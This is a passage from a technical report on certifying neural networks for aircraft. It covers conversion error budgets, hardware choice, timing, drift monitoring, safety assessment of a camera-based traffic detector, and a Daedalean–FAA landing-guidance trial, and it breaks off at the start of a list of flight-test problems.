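IMP-08 to IMP-10 always require new tests of the converted model's performance, stability and robustness. If the supplier verifies all the model's properties on the flight hardware, EASA drops IMP-07, which requires an analysis of how the two platforms differ. Full testing on the flight hardware therefore looks like the better choice for most suppliers.

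The software that converts the model may itself need to be qualified, which means providing evidence that it works correctly. DO-178C requires this when a tool replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output. The strictest criterion applies to tools that could insert an error into the flight software, such as a model compiler. A training framework arguably meets that criterion too, but Cima and colleagues doubt that anyone could qualify one. They suggest that extensive tests of the resulting model might reduce the requirements on the framework.

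### An error budget for two helicopter networks

The draft ED-324/ARP6983 favours carrying the trained model's properties over to the flight hardware. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports that the draft's main objective for this stage is "semantics preservation" of the trained model on the final hardware. The draft puts a precise written description of the model between training and implementation, so that programmers start from a complete specification.

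The supplier chooses how precise that description is. Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, define four levels of precision. The lowest gives only the mathematics. The next adds the number format, the third adds the order of every operation, and the highest adds how the chip carries out each one. At the highest level the copy matches the original bit for bit, but an earlier attempt to achieve this was costly.

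They propose an error budget instead. One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight, and its mean absolute error may be at most 0.07. The trained model achieved 0.053, which leaves 0.017 for the conversion. If no output of the copy differs from the original by more than 0.017, the copy must also meet the requirement. The team repeated this for seven other measures, and the strictest allowed a difference of only 0.008. They then compared the two versions on 4,288 inputs:

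| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The two 16-bit floating-point formats lead to different conclusions because BF16 keeps 8 bits of precision and FP16 keeps 11. Only the 32-bit version ran on the embedded processor, an NXP T1042. The others ran on an Intel server, so their results show the effect of the number format but not of the flight hardware.

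A copy marked "no" in the table may still meet its requirement, because the budget allows for the largest difference occurring on every input in the worst direction, which is unlikely. The 12-bit version might pass a direct test. The verdicts for the team's second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, are less reliable. Two formats fail there even though their largest difference is 0.01 and the limit is 0.015.

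The comparison needs no labels, so a supplier could run both versions on millions of unlabelled images, far more than it could afford to label. But the largest difference in a sample may not be the largest possible, and Valot and colleagues leave a proper proof to future work. They also question whether the test set, on which EASA bases IMP-08, is the right data for finding implementation errors. That set may contain few inputs that cause large rounding errors.

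### Choosing the chip

Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector working on 12-megapixel images at 6 frames a second can need about 10 trillion operations a second. That is about 1.7 trillion per image, or 140,000 per pixel. A 1.5 GHz processor core that completed 8 operations per cycle would need about 14 minutes to process one second of video. Daedalean gives a lower figure for its own products, 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each camera, but expects it to rise.

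Two EASA documents matter most for the choice of hardware. AMC 20-152A covers electronic hardware, including chips bought off the shelf, and AMC 20-193 covers processors with several cores. The main options compare as follows:

| Hardware | Suitability for a camera network | Position under AMC 20-152A | Position under AMC 20-193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General processor (CPU) | Too slow for the network, but well suited to the tracker | Some come with certification evidence | Applies if more than one core is active |
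| Graphics processor (GPU) | Fast, and runs the same tools as training | Not fully covered, and makers withhold the data that applicants need | May fall outside its strict scope, but raises the same problems |
| Programmable logic (FPGA) | Fast, if the supplier designs suitable circuits | Covered, and the supplier can inspect its own design | Relevant only if the design includes several processor cores |
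| Custom chip (ASIC) | Potentially the most efficient, with high initial costs | Covered, but the supplier must certify more of the chip itself | Relevant only if the design includes several processor cores |

An FPGA is a ready-made chip whose circuits the buyer configures, while an ASIC has fixed circuits made to order. Both give the supplier more control over memory and timing than a GPU does. But the supplier has to verify the circuits, and usually also a model compiler that translates the network into instructions for them. Some purchased circuit designs come in a form that engineers can't inspect, which is also part of the problem with GPUs.

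In Appendix B of the second CoDANN report, Daedalean explains why it prefers FPGAs to GPUs. Most of its reasons concern missing information:

- **Documentation.** AMC 20-152A requires access to manuals, known faults and changes. Daedalean could not get enough information even after signing confidentiality agreements, and had to reverse-engineer an open-source driver.
- **Hidden software.** One AMD chip carries about 650 kilobytes of secret microcode, which controls power and the scheduling of work.
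- **Temperature.** Chips may adjust their speed and voltage as they warm up. Outside the maker's specified range, Daedalean saw no feasible way to establish their reliability without the maker's help.
- **Variation between units.** Makers sell large chips with faulty regions switched off, so two units of the same product can have different timing.

Daedalean had already chosen FPGAs, so it was not neutral. Its 2021 appendix also quotes a draft of AMC 20-193. Parts of the argument are weaker for the functions EASA accepts today, because networks are limited to DAL C, and the requirements to consider a chip's maturity and to show that its unused functions do no harm apply only at DAL A or B. But the requirement to define and verify how software uses the chip is not limited to those levels. EASA's 2024 concept paper supports Daedalean's general conclusion, because it says GPUs will need their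 own guidance.

Daedalean considered a GPU difficult but not infeasible to certify under the draft AMC 20-193. The draft assumed that designers assign programs to cores at start-up and leave them there, whereas a GPU assigns work to its cores as it runs. But a GPU running one network executes a few small programs repeatedly on different data, so engineers could measure those programs and build a good model of their timing. They would also have to stop the GPU from blocking the main processor's access to memory, which again requires information that the makers rarely release.

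Suppliers can start from some certifiable parts. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Future of Avionics* describes a reference design by Intel and Daedalean that pairs an 11th-generation Core i7 processor with an Intel Agilex FPGA. Intel provides an evidence package for the processor that supports certification under DO-254 up to DAL A. The article is promotional, and its claim that the design satisfies all requirements is overstated because the package does not cover the circuits in the FPGA or the neural network.

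Code generators offer another route. They translate a network into ordinary C code that existing avionics processes can handle. In 2025, Valot and colleagues used the open-source generators onnx2c and ACETONE for the load network. Neither supported the type of layer in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a commercial design tool for safety-critical software. Both networks take short lists of numbers as inputs, so the experiment shows only that the route works for small networks on an embedded processor, not that it could deliver trillions of operations a second for a camera.

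### Worst-case execution time

At 6 frames a second, the detector has 167 milliseconds for each image. The supplier must show that it never takes longer, so measuring the average time is not enough. Suppose one image in a million takes 250 milliseconds. The detector processes 21,600 images an hour, so this would happen about every 46 hours, and a day of testing would probably miss it.

Most neural networks perform the same number of operations on every image, which makes their running time easier to predict. Cima and colleagues say that networks with a variable number of outputs, which are an exception, may not suit a system with a hard time limit. The amount of computation after the network can also vary. If software compares every pair of candidate boxes to remove duplicates, 1,000 boxes need about 500,000 comparisons and 10,000 need about 50 million. Limiting the number of boxes caps the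 number of comparisons, but the team then needs a requirement for which boxes to drop.

The rest of the variation in timing comes from the hardware. Cores compete for shared memory, and the next piece of data may or may not be in the cache, a small, fast memory. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, suppliers may have to disable three cores of a four-core processor because they cannot show that interference between the cores is under control. This makes the timing easier to predict but wastes much of the chip.

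Many GPU frameworks try several versions of each calculation when the program starts and keep the fastest, so two aircraft could end up running different code. The supplier can avoid this by making the choice once, when it builds the software. Every aircraft would then run the same code, though Daedalean thinks it unlikely that a person could review it.

### What to redo after a change

An approval covers a particular model on particular hardware. When either changes, the supplier carries out a change impact analysis to find out which evidence still holds. EASA's concept paper sets out what to repeat for four kinds of change:

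| Change | Data | Training and tests of the trained model | Conversion and tests of the converted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| New version of the training framework | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
| New place of use, such as another airport | Add data for the new conditions | Repeat, except for the initial planning | Repeat, with the same requirements |
| New task, such as detecting drones as well | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

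After any of these changes, the supplier also repeats the final checks that the data and the verification are complete.

EASA has no separate category for a new model compiler or for retraining the same network with extra images. A new compiler affects only the conversion, so it makes sense to treat it like a new chip. After retraining, the supplier should check the new data and repeat every step that follows that check.

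Retraining can reduce a network's total errors while adding errors on inputs it used to handle correctly. Suppose the old model missed 153 of the 5,100 test aircraft and the new one misses 102. Half of those 102 could be aircraft that the old model detected. The team should list these new misses and look for conditions they share, because pilots may have come to rely on the detector in those conditions.

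According to Daedalean, GPU makers support a design for several years at best, while an aircraft may fly for decades. A supplier that picks a GPU should therefore expect to move its network to a new chip several times and repeat the conversion tests each time.

### Recording data in service

Even if the supplier doesn't change the model, the aircraft's surroundings change, and this can cause drift, a difference between the inputs the model receives and those for which the supplier established its performance. EASA wants the system to check whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits, and to record the results. The safety assessment covers what the system does about a violation during flight.

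EASA lists three uses for the recordings:

- The operator monitors whether it is using the system safely.
- The applicant looks for drift and other departures from expected behaviour across the fleet.
- Accident investigators reconstruct what happened, which requires a crash-resistant recorder in an airborne system.

Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does. For each departure from expected behaviour, the data should show its nature, time and severity, and the sequence of inputs and outputs around it. Taken literally, this would mean storing nearly 780 gigabytes an hour from a camera that takes 6 uncompressed 12-megapixel colour images a second, at 36 megabytes each. A realistic design would keep the tracks and some summary figures, such as brightness and contrast, for the whole flight, and save images only around unusual events.

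Some kinds of drift are easy to see in such records. If drones made up 5% of encounters when the supplier collected its data, 1,000 new encounters should include about 50, give or take 14. A count of 80 would be a clear sign of change. But the detector can only record aircraft that it has detected. If a new type of drone appears that the network cannot detect, the share of drones in the records may even fall. To find these misses, the supplier needs an independent source, such as TCAS records of aircraft that the camera should have picked up, although those records would also omit drones without transponders.

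EASA does not specify how much drift should trigger retraining. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or relies on processes led by developers and operators. Before approval, a supplier has no commercial reason to explain away a bad trend, so it would be wise to agree on retraining thresholds with the regulator then.

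A network that kept learning in flight could in theory correct for drift, but if each aircraft learned from its own flights, its network would soon differ from the rest of the fleet's and from the one the supplier tested. Showing that a single updated network stayed within one percentage point of its measured error would again take 34,500 independent samples. Investigators would also need to know which weights an aircraft had during an accident. With a frozen model, the supplier collects the recordings, retrains on the ground, repeats the tests and applies for approval of the change. This is slow, and the supplier may have to restrict use of the old model until the new one is ready.

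## Fitting the network into the system safety assessment

A system safety assessment starts from what could go wrong for the aircraft and works down to what each part must achieve. For the traffic detector, engineers have to show that the system rarely misses an aircraft altogether, even though its network often misses one in a single image. Methods for doing this are still immature. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, a case study of a system that uses a vision network, identifies safety assessment as a continuing difficulty in certifying machine learning.

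### Hazards of the traffic detector

Cima and colleagues divide the work of the traffic detector and its avoidance logic into five functions: detecting aircraft, tracking them, monitoring the system's own health, exchanging data with the rest of the aircraft, and predicting and avoiding collisions. They list the ways these functions can fail, called failure conditions, and classify each by severity. The table summarizes their main results. A "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

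| Failure condition | Pilot advisory use | Fully autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, system reports it, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Detection lost, system reports it, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without a report, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without a report, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, system reports it | Minor | Hazardous |
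| Wrong output without a report, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output without a report, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

In the advisory use, a reported failure is minor because the pilots can go back to scanning the sky. Without a pilot, an unreported loss of detection is hazardous even in an empty sky, since the aircraft is then one event away from a catastrophe. A false detection could make an autonomous aircraft pitch down near the ground to avoid something that isn't there, so a supplier can't fix missed detections simply by accepting more false ones.

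These classifications give no credit for air traffic control or for collision-avoidance equipment on the other aircraft. But they assume that pilots stay as alert with the detector as without it, which seems optimistic. EASA warns that people come to rely on dependable AI systems without understanding their limits. If pilots scan less, an unreported loss is worse than the table indicates.

### From failure conditions to targets per encounter

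Daedalean and EASA kept the fault tree, the DAL assignment and the tracker analysis out of the public version of their report for confidentiality, but the general method is clear enough to work through with invented numbers.

The allowed rates in the first section are per flight hour, while tests of the network count misses per image or per encounter. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how often threats occur. Suppose one arises every 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The detector may then fail without a report in this share of encounters:

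- **Advisory use (hazardous):** 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻², or 1 in 100.
- **Autonomous use (catastrophic):** 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

The first target matches the example requirement from the third section, to report 99% of aircraft on a collision course in time. Both targets are far easier to test than the rates of 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion considered earlier for a network on its own. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or 3,000 hours of planned encounters. But the targets depend on the assumed threat rate being right. In airspace with ten times as many threats, they would have to be ten times stricter.

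This relief does not apply to the conditions without a threat. Suppose low sun blinds the camera once per 1,000 flight hours and the engineers count this as a loss of detection. If the system does not report it, this rate is 100 times too high for a major failure and 10,000 times too high for a hazardous one. If the system reports it, the failure is minor and the rate is just acceptable. A glare monitor may therefore miss 1 episode in 100 in the advisory use, but only 1 in 10,000 in the autonomous use.

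Safety engineers normally leave software errors out of quantitative safety assessments, but EASA wants a neural network's errors included whenever such an assessment is necessary. The applicant chooses an error metric that reflects the hazard, measures it, adds a margin for unseen inputs, and works out how later processing changes the result. If the network misses 9% of aircraft per image in testing and the generalization bound adds a margin of 1 percentage point, the safety assessment starts from 10%. EASA cautions that this figure is an average and that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is still difficult.

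### Joining detections over time

The tracker predicts where each known aircraft will appear in the next image and looks for a box nearby. If it finds one, it updates the track. If not, it extrapolates the track for a while before dropping it. Cima and colleagues deliberately restrict the network to single images and leave everything that depends on time to conventional software, which engineers know how to analyse.

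A tracker might start a new track when it finds boxes in at least three of five images. If the network misses an aircraft in 10% of images, independently each time, the tracker starts the track within five images 99.1% of the time. If a false box appears at a given spot in 1% of images, also independently, the chance of a false track there is about 1 in 100,000. But the rule doesn't filter out a mistake that repeats across images. Cima and colleagues mention traffic cones that their detector consistently mistook for helicopters, and a tracker would start a track for such a cone just as it would for a real helicopter.

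Misses can also repeat. If the network has an independent 10% chance of a miss on each image, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. But if glare causes a miss on every image in 1 encounter in 1,000, the chance of ten in a row is at least 1 in 1,000, which is 10 million times higher. The table compares the two cases, with an average miss rate of 10% in both.

| Misses in a row | All misses independent | Glare blinds 1 encounter in 1,000 |
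|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Waiting for more images doesn't help. After 100 images, the independent figure would be tiny, but the glare figure would still be 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 meets the advisory target above but is ten times too high for the autonomous target.

### Measuring and bounding the correlation

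Measuring how often a miss follows a miss can greatly understate the risk of a long run of misses, because a rare cause that blinds the detector completely barely affects the correlation between neighbouring images. If the network misses 10% of aircraft overall but 60% right after a miss, and each image depends only on the one before, ten misses in a row have a probability of 0.1 × 0.6⁹, or about 1 in 1,000. In the glare example, the miss rate after a miss is only 10.8%, so misses look almost independent. The same formula gives a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, but the true figure is 1 in 1,000.

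Counting whole encounters is safer here, as it is with the test-set bounds. If the system failed in none of the 5,100 planned test encounters, the supplier could claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,700 encounters.

Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors from runs of errors. An isolated error may vanish when a single pixel changes, so the network will probably get the next image right. A run of errors is more likely where training data were scarce or the task is harder. They link isolated errors to aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise, and runs to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Glare doesn't fit this division well because it causes long runs of misses, but more training data won't help the network detect an aircraft that the sun has washed out of the image.

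A supplier can also estimate how often a known cause will occur. Suppose the camera is blind within 5 degrees of the sun. That circle covers roughly 1/175 of the detector's field of view, which is 220 degrees wide and 66 degrees high. If the sun is in view half the time and threats are equally likely in every direction, about 1 threat in 350 starts out hidden. Such a threat may well stay hidden, because an aircraft on a straight collision course keeps nearly the same bearing until impact.

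A second sensor can reduce failures caused by glare, which no tracker can fix. If a radar missed 1% of the aircraft hidden by the sun, the combined failure rate from glare would be about 1 in 35,000, within the target for autonomous operation. A second network using the same camera would barely help. EASA therefore expects applicants who rely on duplicated functions to check that the functions' errors are uncorrelated.

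### Calibrated confidence

The network assigns a confidence to every bounding box, and a tracker can use it to estimate how strong the evidence for an object is. This works only if the confidences are calibrated, meaning that detections with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks are often not calibrated.

Suppose half of all candidate boxes contain a real aircraft, and the network gives one candidate a confidence of 0.9 in three successive images. Taken at face value, each detection gives odds of 9 to 1 that the aircraft is real. A tracker that treats the images as independent multiplies these odds to get 729 to 1, or an error chance of 1 in 730. If only 70% of such detections are correct, the odds for each are 7 to 3, and the product is about 12.7 to 1, or an error chance of 1 in 14. The network's overconfidence has made the tracker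 understate the chance of error by a factor of more than 50, even before accounting for correlation between the images.

To check whether the network's confidence matches how often it is correct, the team groups its detections by confidence and compares each group with the labels. A common way to correct a mismatch is Platt scaling, which fits a simple adjustment on the validation set. One version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant of 0.39 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to about 0.7, and 0.99 to about 0.85. The boxes stay in the same order of confidence, so the scores better reflect how often the network is wrong, but its errors remain.

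The network's stated position errors need calibration too. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, weighs the predicted position against the measured one according to their expected errors. Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 4 pixels, and the network puts the box 6 pixels to the right of it with a stated typical error of 2 pixels. The filter gives the network's box a weight of 4² ÷ (4² + 2²) = 0.8 and moves the track 4.8 pixels. If the network's typical error is really 8 pixels, the weight should be 0.2 and the track should move only 1.2 pixels.

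Confidence scores that are calibrated on average can still be miscalibrated in particular conditions. Boxes marked 0.7 might be right 90% of the time against clear sky and 50% against forest, so the supplier should check calibration by condition, as it does the miss rate. Calibration on familiar images is also weak evidence of calibration on unfamiliar ones, where a network may assign high confidence to wrong detections.

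### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

EASA distinguishes two situations. If an input lies outside the ODD but the aircraft is still within the system's wider operational domain, another part of the system must deliver the intended behaviour. Outside the operational domain, the system can't perform its function, so it must alert the crew or a higher-level system, and procedures must keep the flight safe. Both responses depend on first detecting the situation.

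Altitude and time of day are easy to check. For images, Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness, contrast and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). They recommend measuring parts of the image separately, because the sun may overexpose one corner while the overall brightness stays normal. Normalising an image can hide the problem, because brightening a very dark image can make its average brightness acceptable without restoring the lost detail.

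More elaborate detectors compress each image into a few numbers. An autoencoder, for instance, is a network trained to compress images and then reconstruct them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training images. A good reconstruction is weaker evidence that the image resembles them, because an unusual image can look ordinary once compressed.

Suppose such a detector flags 95% of out-of-distribution images and 1% of normal ones, and 1 image in 1,000 is out of distribution. Among 100,000 images, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so 91% of its warnings are false. At 6 images a second, it would raise over 200 false flags an hour. If each false flag switched off the traffic detector, each would count as a reported loss of detection, which should happen only about once per 1,000 hours. The designers can require the flag to persist for several images, but this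 delays the warning and won't remove every false flag, because false flags come in runs, as misses do.

A detection rate of 95% would also be too low for glare, because the detector would miss 5 in 100 glare episodes and the advisory use allows only 1 in 100.

Testing the detector is harder still, because it exists partly to catch inputs that nobody thought of. Cima and colleagues ask for a careful estimate of the probability that an out-of-distribution input goes unnoticed. A team can simulate the problem by leaving out one kind of image, such as snow, while building the detector, then testing whether the detector flags it. If the team repeats this for 20 kinds and the detector flags them all, the team can be 95% confident only that the detector misses no more than 14% of kinds. That figure also assumes that the 20 were a random sample of everything unfamiliar, when in fact the team chose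 them from the kinds it could think of.

The network can also fail on familiar inputs. For example, it can miss a white glider against white cloud. That scene may be well within the operational design domain (ODD), in which case the out-of-distribution detector correctly raises no alert.

### Explanations for pilots

In the advisory use, the pilot can catch some of the remaining errors. For each detection, the display can show a small crop of the camera image, so the pilot can confirm the detection if the crop shows a helicopter or discount the alert if it shows a cloud. Cima and colleagues also suggest colouring the points of a track to distinguish actual detections from points the tracker has extrapolated.

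This kind of explanation is more useful than a heatmap, since a pilot with 30 seconds to react has no time to interpret the network's reasoning. But at the example's maximum range, an aircraft is only 9 pixels wide, and enlarging it won't necessarily make it recognisable. In one image in Cima and colleagues' report, a helicopter occupies a single pixel.

More importantly, a crop can expose a false detection but not a missed one, because there is no box to enlarge when the network finds nothing. Cima and colleagues concede that a missing detection may be harder to explain. In a collision-avoidance system, it is also usually more dangerous. A good series of crops could even make matters worse if it leads pilots to assume there is no traffic whenever the display is empty. A display that marks where glare or low contrast makes detection unreliable would help more with misses, because it shows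 pilots where to look.

Cima and colleagues classify a lost or misleading crop as minor because they assume pilots don't need it to decide on an avoiding manoeuvre. A supplier that relies on the crop to filter out false alerts would have to revisit that classification.

### Run-time assurance and fallback functions

In run-time assurance, a conventional monitor watches the complex function during flight and switches control to a simpler recovery function if it detects danger. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones, describes this arrangement. The complex function is meant to need less assurance because the monitor, the switch and the recovery function get full conventional assurance. EASA had not recognised the standard as an acceptable means of compliance when Cima and colleagues wrote.

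They describe a good example, a taxiing system by Cofer and colleagues in which a network finds the runway centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft in any of three cases:

- satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far from the centreline;
- a conventional vision program disagrees strongly with the network;
- an autoencoder finds the camera images unfamiliar.

Cofer and colleagues did not trust the autoencoder enough to make safety depend on it. The navigation check is the strongest of the three because it uses different sensors and a simple limit.

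Cima and colleagues doubt that this works in general. Braking is a simple recovery for a taxiing aircraft, but stopping on an active runway may be dangerous, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. For traffic detection, a monitor would have to find an aircraft itself to detect that the network had missed it. If it could do so reliably, it would be a better detector than the network. They add that switching between controllers can introduce new failures, and that even a perfect monitor can only detect that the network has failed, not make it work.

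The argument is persuasive for complete monitoring, but partial monitoring is still worthwhile. TCAS can detect some of the aircraft that the camera misses, but only those with compatible equipment. A supplier could count this protection for those aircraft but not for others, such as many gliders.

The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, assessed run-time assurance together with contingency management, which means planning what an aircraft should do when something fails. After three years of work, the report did not treat run-time assurance as an established route to approval, and it still called for new AI-specific standards and certification processes and more research on real-time monitoring.

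EASA gives monitors and fallbacks a limited role, which it calls safety risk mitigation. Under objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02, the applicant decides whether incomplete evidence from learning assurance or explainability leaves a risk that needs an extra layer of protection. The layer might be a conventional backup, or a switch that lets the pilot turn off a distracting function. It can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment itself.

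### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from August 2026, shows how much easier it is to protect against a network's errors when engineers know the right answer for every input. For the collision-avoidance networks HCAS and VCAS, a separate table of exceptions lists every input that the network gets wrong. In flight, software checks this table first and uses the network's answer only if the input isn't listed.

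A neural network and a list of exceptions replace the original table to save memory. A real ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 gigabytes even after developers reduce it by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A small network saves space but tends to make more mistakes, which lengthens the list of exceptions. The developers looked for the smallest combined size and got the best results from networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each. Together, the network and exceptions were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

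The difference between the two systems comes largely from the exceptions. At the accuracies reported earlier, HCAS needs about 7,000 exceptions and VCAS about 800,000, so exceptions take up most of the space in VCAS. In an earlier design, the network took up most of the space, with about 122 megabytes compared with 162 kilobytes for the exceptions.

This approach may be hard to scale up to the full ACAS X systems, which have up to 10,000 times as many possible states as these simplified versions. If the error rate stayed the same, a table 10,000 times the size of the VCAS table would produce about 8 billion exceptions, far too many for the flight computer. Checking every entry would also take much longer.

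A safety net also protects only the version of the network that the developers checked. If the flight hardware rounds differently from the hardware used for the check, and two options have nearly equal scores, the network may choose a different option for an input that isn't among the exceptions. The developers should therefore run the full check on the converted network, using the flight hardware or an exact simulation of it.

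### Whether protection can lower the network's DAL

EASA does not allow a tracker or monitor to justify a lower DAL for the network when both are inside the same ML constituent. The tracker normally belongs to the same constituent as the network, so it can reduce the probability of a missed aircraft but not the network's DAL.

As Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule, being part of a larger system does not justify a lower assurance level for the network either. EASA lets the safety analysis assign different levels to different ML constituents of one system, so the system's design still has some influence on the levels. Its wording is less clear about the effect of a conventional monitor outside the constituent. A supplier whose plan depends on such a monitor should resolve this with EASA before building anything.

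The question matters because the traffic detector has hazardous failure conditions even in advisory use. By the table in the first section, these lead to DAL B, one level above EASA's current limit. EASA says the landing system from the first CoDANN project can also contribute to hazardous failures. On a plain reading, both examples used to develop the guidance are too critical for EASA to approve under it. To stay within the limit, a supplier would have to narrow the function so that its worst failure is no worse than major, or persuade EASA to accept credit for protection outside the constituent.

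Cima and colleagues argue against credit for run-time assurance for now. They want the network, tracker and out-of-distribution monitor to carry a high assurance level together, and leave possible credit to future work. That caution makes sense for the traffic detector, because glare can cause both the network and any monitor that shares its camera to fail. The case for a lower DAL is stronger for the landing system, because a simple monitor could compare its position estimate with satellite navigation. The supplier would still need evidence that the two rarely fail together, and EASA would have to change its rule.

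## What happened when the process was tried

Published trials cover landing guidance, cruise-level advice, airport-sign reading and traffic detection. They range from flights with FAA staff on board to a test on an ordinary PC. No published account describes a neural network completing certification.

### Landing guidance with the FAA

The FAA and Daedalean studied the landing system from the first CoDANN project in a year-long project that ended in September 2021. One aim was to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's rules. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the work from Daedalean's side. The report is dated November 2021, but the FAA released it in May 2022, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), which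 reproduces Daedalean's press release.

A camera under the wing takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One network finds the runway in the image. A second network receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline, including the vanishing point where its two sides would meet. Ordinary software combines these with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. A Kalman filter then smooths the result. The system is meant to give guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, in daylight with at least 4 kilometres of visibility.

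The team assigned DAL D to finding the runway and DAL C to guidance and monitoring when the system only advises the pilot. Guidance and monitoring need DAL A for autonomous landing. The worst advisory failure, wrong guidance without a warning, counts as major because a pilot in clear daylight can see the runway and correct the approach. However, EASA says the landing system can contribute to hazardous failures, which would lead to DAL B. Whether the advisory system falls within EASA's limit therefore depends largely on how far the safety assessment can rely on the pilot to correct errors.

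### The landing data and the network's errors

The team labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and generated 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling took about 1,100 hours, at about 20 seconds per image.

To check coverage, the team divided the ranges of three position parameters into ten intervals each, which gives 1,000 boxes. About 700 of them contained at least one image. This 70% figure overstates coverage, because a box counts as filled even if it contains only one image. Most of the empty boxes represent positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The data also had too little bad weather, no desert and no runways wider than 50 metres. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the data were not complete enough.

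The team did not prepare a test set, citing time and cost, and used validation images instead. The table shows errors in the vertical position of the vanishing point for a network partway through training. The last column gives the share of errors no larger than the typical error the network predicted. This share should be about 68%.

| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images (pixels) | Within the stated error |
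|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images, same flights as training | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Separate approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Separate approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Separate approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways left out of training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

The median error on unfamiliar runways is about ten times the error on randomly chosen images. Some of those random images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so the comparison shows the effect, in a real system, of the leakage described in the section on data. The network was also far too confident on the unfamiliar runways, so a tracker that relied on its predicted errors would give these poor estimates too much weight. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways.

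The generalization bounds look much better than the figures in this table because they leave out one runway whose errors were biased and assume a test set of a million images, which had not been collected. Collecting that many would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

Those million images would not be independent, either. The team found that errors persist for about 3 seconds, or roughly 20 images, which makes a million images equivalent to about 50,000 independent ones. The true number is probably lower, because the calculation first subtracts each approach's average error and so leaves out correlation from errors that stay the same for a whole approach, such as a bias on one runway.

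The team also blurred parts of the images to see what the network relied on. Blurring the runway usually increased the error much more than blurring everything else, which is reassuring. The network was also sensitive to the horizon, so it would be sensible to add tests in which the horizon is hidden or misleading.

### Unfamiliar images and position accuracy

The out-of-distribution monitor scores each runway crop and rejects those that score above a threshold. At their chosen threshold, Balduzzi and colleagues report a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. Recall rises as they relax the threshold, so the figures must describe the images the monitor accepts. It accepted 96.4% of real runway images, and 1.4% of the images it accepted were not runways. These figures are not enough to calculate the share of false runways it caught, which also depends on how many there were.

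The false runways were mistakes that the first network had made in flight. They are a realistic but narrow test, with no snow, fog or damaged lenses. The real runways that the monitor rejected were very distant, very close or hard to see, so a stricter threshold would also shorten the range at which the system works.

To test position accuracy, the team simulated 20 runs each of a straight and a curved approach. Without a filter, small errors in the runway's outline became large errors in altitude and sideways position, especially on the curved approach. The Kalman filter removed the large outliers. But the simulation drew an independent error for each image, while the errors the team had measured last for seconds. Averaging 12 independent errors makes the typical error about 3.5 times smaller, but it hardly reduces an error that persists through all 12 images. The simulation therefore probably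 overstates the accuracy.

The team compared the system with GPS in flight. On the first approach, the guidance began at 1.9 nautical miles and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. The team allowed for a GPS error of 10 metres, which changes the measured glide path by about 0.13 degrees at 1.9 nautical miles and 0.37 degrees at 0.3 nautical miles. GPS was therefore too coarse to confirm agreement to within 0.3 degrees near the runway.

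### What went wrong over Florida

On 31 March 2021, a pilot from Avidyne flew a modified Cessna 182 on two flights, which lasted about three and a quarter hours in total. The report's summary counts 18 approaches, while its appendix plots 20. Some were to runways left out of training, and others included sharp turns, a steep 8-degree descent or glare from a low sun. The system gave useful guidance on most of them. These were the main problems:

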